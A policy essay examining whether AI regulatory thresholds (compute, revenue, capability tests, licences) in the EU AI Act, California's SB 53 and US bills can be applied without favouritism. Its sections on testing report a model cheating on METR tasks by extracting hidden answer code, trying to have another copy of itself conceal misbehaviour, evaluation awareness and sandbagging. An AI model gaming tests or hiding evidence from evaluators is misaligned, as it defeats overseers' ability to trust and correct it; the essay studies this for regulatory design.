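On paper, these thresholds pass Buterin's first rule. A developer in Paris has the same duty at the same number of operations as one in Hangzhou or San Francisco, and a new developer is covered once it crosses the threshold, without anyone deciding to include it.

The people who chose the compute thresholds knew a good deal about which developers would exceed them. When EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the Commission explained that the threshold would cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) still attributed such models to "a handful of companies". The Commission also says that it may update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models". Supporters of SB 53 likewise pointed out, in a statement that the California Legislature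 printed, that the bill applied only to companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

A legislator can know whom a rule will affect without aiming at them. An engineer who sets a weight limit for a bridge may know which hauliers own the heaviest lorries, but those hauliers have no grievance, because too much weight breaks bridges. For an AI threshold, the same defence depends on how closely compute tracks danger, which is much less certain. A round number helps a little, because a threshold of 2.3 × 10²⁵ would look more like it was chosen with particular companies in mind than one of 10²⁵ does.

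Even so, a lawmaker limited to powers of ten still has to choose among them, and the choice can determine whether a model is covered. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the model over the European threshold and under the Californian one. France and Germany pushed to raise the EU threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. A higher threshold would still apply to every developer, even though these governments wanted it to help particular ones.

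Revenue tests narrow the class further. Suppose one company has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and earns $20 billion a year, while a start-up has trained an equally large model with investors' money and earns $50 million. Under SB 53, only the first company is a large frontier developer, so the start-up escapes most of the duties even if its model is just as dangerous. Such a start-up is plausible because investors sometimes give billions of dollars to AI companies that have no product. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, was in that position in April 2025, having raised about $3 billion.

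The best defence of the revenue test is that rich companies can afford compliance. The test evens out the burden of a fixed cost, but it regulates equal dangers unequally. The history of California's revenue threshold weakens this defence. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill's sponsors raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million "to address opposition concerns". The change named no company, but it exempted every company with revenue between the two figures from the duties of large developers. Such bargains are ordinary in a legislature, but Buterin's first and third rules are meant to prevent them.

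California counts affiliates' revenue along with the developer's, so a rich company can't escape the revenue test by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales. Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the definition of an affiliate, which covers anyone who controls the developer, anyone it controls and anyone under the same control. An investor that pays for most of the computing without gaining control is not an affiliate, so its revenue doesn't count, however large.

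### What outsiders can check

Anyone can read the thresholds, so they satisfy the first half of Buterin's second rule. The other half is much harder to satisfy, because it requires checking how developers and officials apply the thresholds. Companies already have to calculate their revenue, and auditors check the accounts of those listed on a stock exchange. There is no such routine for FLOP, and each developer makes its own count.

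The Commission lets a developer use any estimation method as long as the result is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A developer that estimates 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10²⁵ within the permitted error. If an estimate falls between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵, the true total could be on either side of the threshold. For the model with 100 billion parameters, that range corresponds to about 13 to 24 trillion tokens.

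Developers can also calculate their compute from their hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Ten thousand chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, perform 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days at 40% of their peak and 9.1 × 10²⁴ at 35%. An outsider could not tell 35% from 40% by counting the buildings and estimating the electricity bill.

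A developer that crosses the EU line must notify the Commission within two weeks, and before training finishes if it can foresee the crossing. A developer whose estimate falls below the line does not have to send this notice, so officials may never see its calculation. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The public also cannot always tell who is under scrutiny. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, including questions about safety and security, and that the Commission has not named the recipients. Those who design inspections would need to work out whether an inspector could check a declared figure without exposing secrets.

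Outsiders who try to count the models above a threshold have to guess about many of them. The EU also has a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, above which a model that generates language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose and carries lighter duties. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* reports that Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates training compute, had identified at least 201 models above this lower threshold and another 126 that might be.

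The newest count of models above the 10²⁵ threshold is more than 30, which Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) attributes to a May 2026 Epoch update. This report is second-hand, and its claim that the count had recently more than doubled is doubtful, since Epoch had already announced a count of over 30 in mid-2025. The true number is probably higher by now. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

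Accounts conflict on whether any model exceeds the 10²⁶ line. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that none does and that the line is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. That can't be right, because models just above 10²⁵ are already less than one order of magnitude below the line, and Epoch estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, had used more than 4 × 10²⁶. Brookings also estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, but it covers a company only if that company has trained or begun training a model above the line. If careful readers disagree about whether the law applies to anything, an ordinary observer cannot easily tell whether it covers every developer it should.

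### How many numbers are in one number?

A compute threshold is a single number, but developers have to decide which compute counts toward it. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, including compute used to generate private training data, even data the developer then discards. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100.

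The guidelines then exempt a number of things:

- the generation of training data that is publicly accessible
- tests of the finished model
- experiments that only teach the developer's staff something
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score another model's answers
- the training of a parent model whose outputs the developer uses to train a smaller one

Each exemption has a reason. Public synthetic data, for example, may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. But each is also a choice that helps some developers more than others, and the Commission says the list may change as technology evolves. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The statute's 10²⁵ threshold is simple and leaves little room for discretion, but much of the flexibility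 in applying it comes from an annex that few voters will read.

The rule is still fairly simple by Buterin and Weyl's standard. The exemptions mostly serve to measure the work that went into a model, and none would let an official single out a company at will. A committee that graded each developer's trustworthiness would have far more room to show favouritism.

### Where discretion returns

The EU AI Act lets officials designate a model that falls below the compute threshold and excuse one that lies above it.

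Designation rests on the seven criteria of Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces. They are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, the model's reach in the EU market and its number of registered users. Some are precise. For instance, a model has high reach if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. But the Annex gives the criteria no weights, and the recital that Mishcon de Reya quotes calls for an "overall assessment", so two officials could agree on every measurement of a model and still reach opposite decisions.

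The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A developer that objects can ask for a reassessment only after six months and only with new reasons. The Commission does not seem close to adopting more precise criteria. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), it gave the systemic-risk criteria low priority in its 2026 plans but kept a review of the compute threshold on the agenda.

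A developer above the line can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, usually because the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Promises of safety measures don't help, because the Commission treats them as ways of managing a risk that still exists. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while officials consider the case. Before refusing, the Commission must let the developer see the file and respond to a draft decision, and it must give reasons for its final decision.

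These safeguards protect the applicant better than they reassure its rivals, who can't see the confidential evidence. If the Commission excuses one company and refuses another, an outsider, like the observer of Buterin's cancer committee, can't tell whether the decisions were fair.

This discretion also matters more the longer the threshold stays fixed. The Commission says that "the most advanced models" is a moving category, not a fixed level of ability. When two models were above the threshold, both could plausibly belong to that category, but with dozens above it, most of their developers can argue that theirs does not. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, officials will have to decide case by case, and the threshold will mostly determine who has to ask for an exemption, although legislators meant it to settle the question.

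Under the guideline on modified models, a company that further trains somebody else's model normally takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than one-third of the compute that went into the original. The Commission defends this relative test as a way to ensure "equal treatment of models regardless of the number of their parameters". The test treats models equally in terms of data, but not in terms of compute. Suppose two developers each train a model on 15 trillion tokens, one with 10 billion parameters and the other with 100 billion. Anyone who modifies either model reaches the limit at 5 trillion additional tokens, but that takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP for the smaller model and 3 × 10²⁴ for the larger one.

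A larger inequality comes from secrecy. If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate the original compute of a model with systemic risk, its limit is one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If the original took 10²⁷ FLOP, a modifier that knows this may use about 3.3 × 10²⁶ before it acquires the duties, a hundred times the limit for one that doesn't know and can't estimate the figure. A developer that disclosed the figure to its partners and withheld it from competitors could influence which of them the law covers. The guideline therefore gives a private company a power that Buterin would not want to give an official, though I know of no evidence that anyone has used it, and few modifications today are that large.

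### Does the line find the dangerous models?

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". A compute threshold can catch harmless models, which costs their developers money, or miss dangerous ones, which defeats the purpose of the rule. Specialised models can easily fall below it. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with this by setting a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ for most models and 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. The second threshold made the rule less simple but probably more useful. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone could learn much from it.

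Distillation creates a gap for general models too. In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student gains some of the teacher's skill with much less compute. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion parameters took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Generating 2 trillion tokens of text with it takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on that text takes another 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The EU guidelines count both of these steps but not the teacher's training, so the student's total is about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the threshold.

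The gap is smaller than this calculation suggests if the law already covers the teacher model's developer and that developer has removed dangerous abilities before anyone copies them. It's larger if a careless company distils a careful company's model and leaves out the safeguards. New York's legislature tried to close the gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered distilled models if the compute for them cost more than $5 million. To enforce such a clause, a regulator would have to prove where a model's training data came from.

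LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, as another technique that undermines the threshold. The guidelines published five months later partly address this, since their general rule counts any compute that changes the model's parameters, but they exclude compute used to run a finished model. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes. Writing 100,000 tokens of reasoning before an answer, instead of 1,000, takes a hundred times as much compute and may let the model solve much harder problems, yet its training total stays the same. Fifty million answers of a million tokens each would use 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as the threshold itself.

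Splitting training between several owners does not automatically avoid the EU threshold, because compute is counted per model, not per data centre. If a consortium trains a model, the Commission usually treats the consortium's coordinator as the developer, though it decides case by case. The threshold is harder to enforce when there is no coordinator to hold responsible, but so far this is a small problem. INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect trained in 2024 on machines across three continents, had 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Its training took 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is below even the EU's lower threshold, and the project had an identifiable organiser.

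A compute threshold is harder to apply when a model has successive owners. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2.9 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.19 × 10²⁵, but the first company never crossed the threshold, and the second used slightly less than one-third of the original compute, so under the guidelines it normally has no developer's duties. California's rule avoids this gap by adding the compute used for later modifications to that of the original training, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. Read literally, though, the rule could make a start-up a frontier developer for slightly adjusting an open model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and only the revenue test would then exempt it from most of the duties.

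Buterin criticized California's SB 1047 for this kind of weakness, calling it overfitted. The bill's main test required both more than 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. In *d/acc*, Buterin rejected the common complaint that the bill threatened open-source AI, because he thought its thresholds were high enough to spare all but the most powerful models. He cited two pieces of evidence for overfitting: DeepSeek-V3, a very high-quality Chinese model that cost only about $6 million to train, and models such as OpenAI's o1, for which costs were moving from training to use.

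The $6 million figure overstates the point somewhat, because it covers only the final training run and not DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments. But a threshold measured in operations instead of dollars would still miss DeepSeek-V3. The model uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took an estimated 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about one-third of the EU threshold and one-thirtieth of California's. Buterin's first choice was to hold people liable for the damage they cause with AI, which doesn't require predicting how developers will build it. He also warned that governments tend to exempt their own armed forces, and the EU Act does exclude military systems.

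Defenders of thresholds reply that a threshold is only a filter, and that the tests that follow can clear the harmless models. This is a good answer to the charge that a threshold catches too much, since a mistake then leads only to a round of unnecessary testing. It does not help with a model that the threshold misses, because nobody is required to test it.

Supporters can reply that the most capable models have usually been among the largest, so a compute threshold catches new dangers where they first appear, before smaller developers reproduce them. That argument is reasonable as long as regulators can act on the early warning. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP were dangerous, European officials could designate it based on an overall assessment under Annex XIII. In California, its developer would have no duties under SB 53 unless it had also trained a model above the threshold, because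 legislators removed smaller models from the bill, along with the Attorney General's power to adjust its definitions by regulation.

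## Can a rule based on what a model can do be applied without favour?

A capability threshold would cover a small model that has learned dangerous skills from a larger one, which a compute threshold can miss, and it would exempt a huge model that turned out to be harmless. But the ability to carry out a cyberattack can't be counted the way FLOPs can. Somebody has to choose which harm to test for, write the tests, set a pass mark, get the model to perform at its best and interpret the result, and each step gives that person a chance to favour a developer.

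### From a harm to a verdict

OpenAI went through most of these steps with GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. Cyberattacks are one of the harms in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as reaching the "Critical" level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. The definition names no company, but "many" could mean five systems or fifty, and experts can disagree about which systems are well protected.

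OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI then built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on these than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found a way to run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file, and a way to give an ordinary user's account full control.

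*Path to Astra* doesn't specify how many of the 20 flaws a model must exploit to count as Critical, and OpenAI reached its verdict by weighing the evidence as a whole. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, had said only that the company could not rule out the Critical level. The missing threshold matters little for Astra, because a model that breaks into a hardened browser has plainly shown a dangerous ability, but it would matter a great deal for a model that managed half as much.

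### One model, several scores

A numerical pass mark would not remove the judgement, because testers can get very different numbers from the same model. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. This is the length of the software tasks, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored such attempts:

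| Scoring of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a law put duties on every model with an estimated horizon above 48 hours. Sol would be exempt under METR's standard method but covered under either of the others. The best method depends on the harm the law is meant to prevent. A stolen answer is no evidence that a model can do the work of the engineers it might replace, but breaking into the test's hidden files is some evidence that it can carry out cyberattacks.

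METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be right, but an outsider can't derive it from the published numbers.

The software around the model can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3, run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of puzzle games without instructions. Its scores compare a model's efficiency with that of human players. A harness is the program that shows the model each screen and passes back its moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which preserves only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning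 between moves and condenses long histories.

ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, and the twelve scores ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%. If a law set the threshold at 50%, Astra would exceed it in nine of the twelve runs. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning but 17.5% at the low setting, so a tester can't find a model's best performance just by raising the reasoning effort.

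ARC Prize defends having two harnesses by saying that they measure different things. The Standard harness compares all models through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its own developer built for it. Readers easily mix the two up. After Astra's release, the comparison that spread was 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed this out after TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage.

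Equal treatment here depends on the baseline, much as Raz argued. A single harness gives every developer the same conditions but handicaps models trained to work differently. Separate harnesses let each model do its best, but then part of the score reflects the developer's own engineering. For a safety rule, the higher score is usually the better guide, since an attacker would also use the best harness available. A regulator could publish a list of harnesses and a spending limit in advance, then count each model's highest score.

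That would work only if developers told the regulator how to get the best results from their models. Today they have a commercial reason to do so. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. If a high score brought a ban or expensive duties, a developer would have a reason to hide such settings, and the regulator might then conclude that the model was far less able than it was.

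### What can an outsider check?

Anthropic classifies its Claude models by chemical and biological risk. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic reasons that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had released three weeks earlier, and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. In Anthropic's view, these weaknesses limit how far the model can stand in for scarce human experts.

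This finding is harder to check than OpenAI's because Anthropic claims that an ability is absent. A working exploit proves that a model can produce one. Once software makers have repaired the flaws that Astra found, outside experts could examine them and confirm that they were real. A model's failure to design a new weapon proves less, since it might have succeeded with better instructions or more time. Outsiders also have more reason to want a check, because a verdict of "not CB-2" spares a developer the stricter precautions, whereas OpenAI's verdict imposed precautions on OpenAI, although it also advertised Astra's power.

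Comparing a new model with an earlier one can also miss gradual improvement. If each of five successive models is 10% better than the one before, the last is 61% better than the model that experts originally examined. Anthropic partly guards against this by checking whether particular weaknesses persist. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted similar comparisons for an earlier model as sensible. But he objected that Anthropic's tests of autonomy were "fully saturated", meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them, and that the company was relying on impressions instead.

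Outside testers cover only part of the evidence. The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI on Astra, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the firm's FrontierCyber suite, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is good evidence of a large improvement, but it doesn't determine whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition of Critical. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR as one of the model's external evaluators. However, METR (2026) explains in its summary that it studied whether Opus 5.5 would speed up AI research and did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, so its involvement doesn't support the verdict on weapons.

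### Open rules and secret questions

Buterin's demand for public verifiability is hard to meet here, because publishing a capability test in full would ruin it. Developers could train a model on the published questions, which is why the foundation reports record scores only on hidden tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Under a legal threshold, a developer would instead be tempted to train its model to fail the published questions while leaving it able to do similar tasks. A good test of whether a model can design a weapon also contains questions, and especially reference answers, that nobody should publish.

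Buterin allows secret inputs, such as ballots. But the questions in a capability test are more like the instructions for counting the ballots, because whoever writes them influences the result, so keeping the questions secret hides part of the rule.

ARC Prize's published testing policy shows how much trust a hidden test still requires. Testers have to send the questions to the developers' own computers, so ARC Prize makes developers agree not to keep the data, admits that some may leak anyway, and releases a new version of the test roughly once a year. It also watches the gap between scores on public and hidden tasks, since a narrowing gap may mean that developers have seen the hidden ones. Staff and board members with an interest in a developer must disclose it and stay out of decisions about that developer. A panel of academics reviews the policy but not every result.

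Even with these precautions, ARC Prize chooses which models to test at its own discretion. To qualify for its main leaderboard, a commercial provider must earn more than $10 million a month, which is meant to show that customers are testing the model on real work. The policy also caps each run on the hidden tasks at $10,000, yet Astra's runs are listed as costing between about $17,000 and $50,000. ARC Prize may have had a good reason for the difference, but neither the policy nor the results explain it. A private benchmark can make such exceptions without much harm, but if a regulator did the same, rivals would ask why one developer's model got five times the permitted budget.

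A regulator could reduce the need for trust by publishing a cryptographic hash of its hidden test, including the questions and the scoring program, before testing anyone. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint. When the regulator later released the file, anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody had altered the test after seeing the results. This works well for questions about cyberattacks, which become fairly harmless once software makers fix the flaws. Questions about making a pathogen stay dangerous, so only a vetted panel could open that file. The hash also can't show that the questions were fair.

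Fixing the scoring method in advance would remove another opportunity for favouritism. If the law had prescribed METR's standard method, Sol's horizon would have been 11.3 hours, and nobody could have accused METR of choosing the figure to help OpenAI. But METR would still have thought the figure unreliable. Testers who have to revise a test can at least do so openly. For example, OpenAI (2026) noted in its system card for Astra on 22 September that it had updated some of its alignment tests since the model's release, and it added results from the updated tests.

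Using several testers guards against a dishonest one. If each of three testers has a 10% chance of skewing its verdict in a developer's favour, and they act independently, a majority will do so only 2.8% of the time. That independence is doubtful when all three need the same developer's permission to test the model. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR states that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information. It also warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

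### Models that recognise a test

These remedies all assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model can also pick up clues that it is being tested, and it might learn to act on them without any engineer intending it, because training rewards whatever behaviour scores well.

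Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness, and call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and OpenAI had told METR of cases in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. These observations make a low score harder to interpret, but they do not show that a model has hidden a dangerous ability from its testers.

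Testers can look for sandbagging by reading the reasoning a model produces before it answers, as METR could with Sol, or by training the model further on the task to see whether its score jumps. Both methods need access that only the developer can grant. METR found Sol's overt misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. METR also said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. An ordinary test before release can't show whether such a model has learned this or really behaves better.

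### Making honesty pay

A regulator could also try to get developers with bad models to choose to stay out of the market. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, work out when this is possible. In their model, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence from a menu that is the same for everyone. The licence determines how much the developer can charge, depending on the evidence from tests. Under a good menu, developers that break the regulator's requirement expect to lose money with every licence, and each developer that meets it expects a profit with at least one.

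Suppose the law requires a model to give dangerous help on fewer than 10% of test questions. The entry fee is $9 million, and the regulator draws one question at random. The developer may earn $10 million if the model's answer is safe and nothing if it is dangerous. A developer whose model fails on 20% of questions expects to earn $8 million, so it loses $1 million on average by entering. One whose model fails on 5% expects to earn $9.5 million, so it makes a profit on average. Neither has to report its failure rate, because the regulator can infer which side of 10% it is on from its decision to enter or stay out.

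Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists only if the services that break the requirement form a closed, convex set. This mainly means that a random mixture of two failing services must also fail. A single limit like the one above meets the condition, but a checklist often doesn't. For example, the law might set the 10% limit separately for biology and for cyberattacks. If one model gives dangerous help on 16% of biology questions and 2% of cyber questions, and another has the opposite rates, each breaks one limit. But if the developer sends each question to one of the two models at random, with equal probability, the service gives dangerous help on 9% of each kind and passes. A regulator that tried to exclude this mixture would also exclude an honest developer's single model with the same 9% rates.

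The result matters for capability thresholds because many are checklists. OpenAI's Critical level is one, since either of its two conditions is enough. But the proof depends on assumptions that fit ordinary products better than the most powerful AI models. It assumes that developers know how their models will perform in the tests, care about expected profit and ignore what their rivals do. A company that expects to win a race may accept losing the fee. The licence also affects only what a developer earns from customers, so it doesn't discourage a company or an army from using a dangerous model internally. And if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, the regulator bases the licence on evidence that doesn't show how the model behaves with customers. Singh and colleagues tested their method on fairness and on models that rely on misleading patterns in data, not on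 dangerous abilities.

A shared menu has an advantage by Buterin's standard because officials don't decide who enters. But the fee favours rich developers, and few voters could follow the proof that the menu is sound.

### Capability against compute

| Standard | Compute threshold | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Name no specific people or outcomes | One number for all, though lawmakers can foresee whom it covers | One definition for all, but the choice of tests can suit some developers |
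| Make rules and execution verifiable | The number is public; the FLOP count is hard to check | The definition is public; the questions and much of the evidence are secret |
| Keep it simple | One number, plus rules for counting | A pass mark, plus choices of tests, tools, budget and scoring |
| Change it rarely | The number can stay, but better methods weaken it | The definition can stay, but the tests wear out quickly |
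| Efficacy | Misses small dangerous models | Catches them if somebody tests them and the ability shows |

A rule based on compute is much simpler and easier to verify than one based on what a model can do. An inspector with a developer's records could recalculate a misreported FLOP count, whereas two honest testers with full access to the same model can still disagree about what it can do. The two kinds of rule are closer in how much they change, since definitions of ability also get revised. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic has reworded CB-2 in what the company calls a clarification.

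The argument for capability thresholds is that they are effective, but that depends on which models get tested. Expert assessments like those of Astra take too much time and money for a regulator to repeat on every small model. If officials choose which models to test, they can burden one developer and overlook another before any testing begins. Testing every model above a compute threshold would prevent that, but small, distilled models would again escape. Random checks on smaller models would avoid singling out any developer in advance and give their developers some reason to be careful, though a dangerous model could still go untested for a long time.

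## Can licences be granted without favouritism?

How easily a licensing authority can favour its friends depends mainly on whether it may refuse an applicant that meets every published condition. Under American gun law, officials in "shall-issue" states must give a carry permit to anyone who meets the listed conditions, while officials in "may-issue" states could still refuse. New York's officials could refuse anyone who didn't show "proper cause", until the Supreme Court struck down that requirement in 2022.

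### One training run, two kinds of licence

Suppose a law forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP without a licence, and two companies, Alder and Birch, each plan a run of 3 × 10²⁶. In the rule-bound version of the law, the authority must issue a licence within 30 days to any company that submits three certificates. The first shows that an accredited security firm spent 60 days trying to steal a decoy file from the company's servers and failed, the second that the company has $500 million of insurance, and the third that an inspector saw the company's shut-off switch work. Alder and Birch both submit the certificates, so both get licences.

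In the discretionary version, the authority may issue a licence if it is satisfied that the run is consistent with public safety. Alder gets a licence in three weeks, while Birch is refused after eight months in a letter saying that its safety culture is weak. That assessment may be right, but Birch's investors will notice that Alder's founder is an old friend of the minister.

Neither law names a company. But "consistent with public safety" has the same defect as Buterin's ban on prejudiced posts, because officials judge the result themselves. Outsiders can check three certificates against a list of three conditions, but they can't verify that an official was satisfied. The discretionary law is shorter but less simple in Buterin and Weyl's sense, because with ten applicants it allows all 1,024 combinations of approvals and refusals. Officials can change how they interpret it without ever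 changing its wording, so each application gives them the same chance to reward friends that Buterin feared frequent amendments would create.

The rule-bound version can still favour some applicants through its conditions. Requiring applicants to have already trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP without a serious incident would shut out every newcomer, even though the requirement seems prudent and would treat Alder and Birch alike. The three certificates also do not cover what the finished model can do, so Alder would not have broken any condition of its licence if its model turned out to be good at designing viruses.

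### Why proponents want licences, and discretion

Markus Anderljung and colleagues made the early case for licences in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Fines punish a developer after the damage, and some damage is hard to undo. When Meta shared its LLaMA model with selected researchers in February 2023, users posted the model's parameters on public websites within a week. A licence lets a regulator check precautions beforehand, as regulators already do for aircraft, power plants, medicines and banks. Smith likewise argued for licences throughout a model's life cycle in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024).

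*Frontier AI Regulation* distinguishes a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop it. The argument for licensing development is that thieves can steal a model before its release and that companies use models internally long before customers do. American law has precedents for licensing research. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate to fly them, and most laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections. The paper would reserve licences for the riskiest activities and warns that requiring them for the models of 2023 could be excessive.

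The proposal is rule-bound in form, because a developer would get and keep a deployment licence by showing that it complied with specified safety standards. But those standards include scrutiny by outside experts and a thorough risk assessment, and somebody would have to judge whether an assessment was thorough. The paper acknowledges that good methods for testing dangerous abilities did not yet exist.

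Proponents have good reason to leave room for that judgement, because nobody can list every danger in advance. Suppose researchers identify a new kind of danger every two years on average, and adding one to the legal list takes 18 months. On average, the list will be missing 0.75 known dangers, and a rule-bound authority would have to license a model that posed one of them. Discretion closes this gap if officials recognise the danger and are willing to act on it. But the same discretion also lets an official overlook an unlisted danger in a friend's model.

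### The bills in Congress

The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) comes closer to creating a licence than any other bill before Congress. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced it that September. It would ban the release of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless the developer took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and violators would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could release a model that did terribly in the tests.

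The energy secretary would have discretion over information requests, because a developer must hand over whatever the secretary requests and needs for the programme. This may include the model's code, training data and parameters. The bill sets no deadline for the tests, so an official could delay one company by asking it for more. In other respects the bill follows Buterin's advice. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the secretary could change the compute threshold only if Congress passed the change into law. The bill leaves the harder decisions for later, as the secretary would have to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements, within 360 days. Senator Blackburn's office has published a draft bill that contains a similar evaluation programme.

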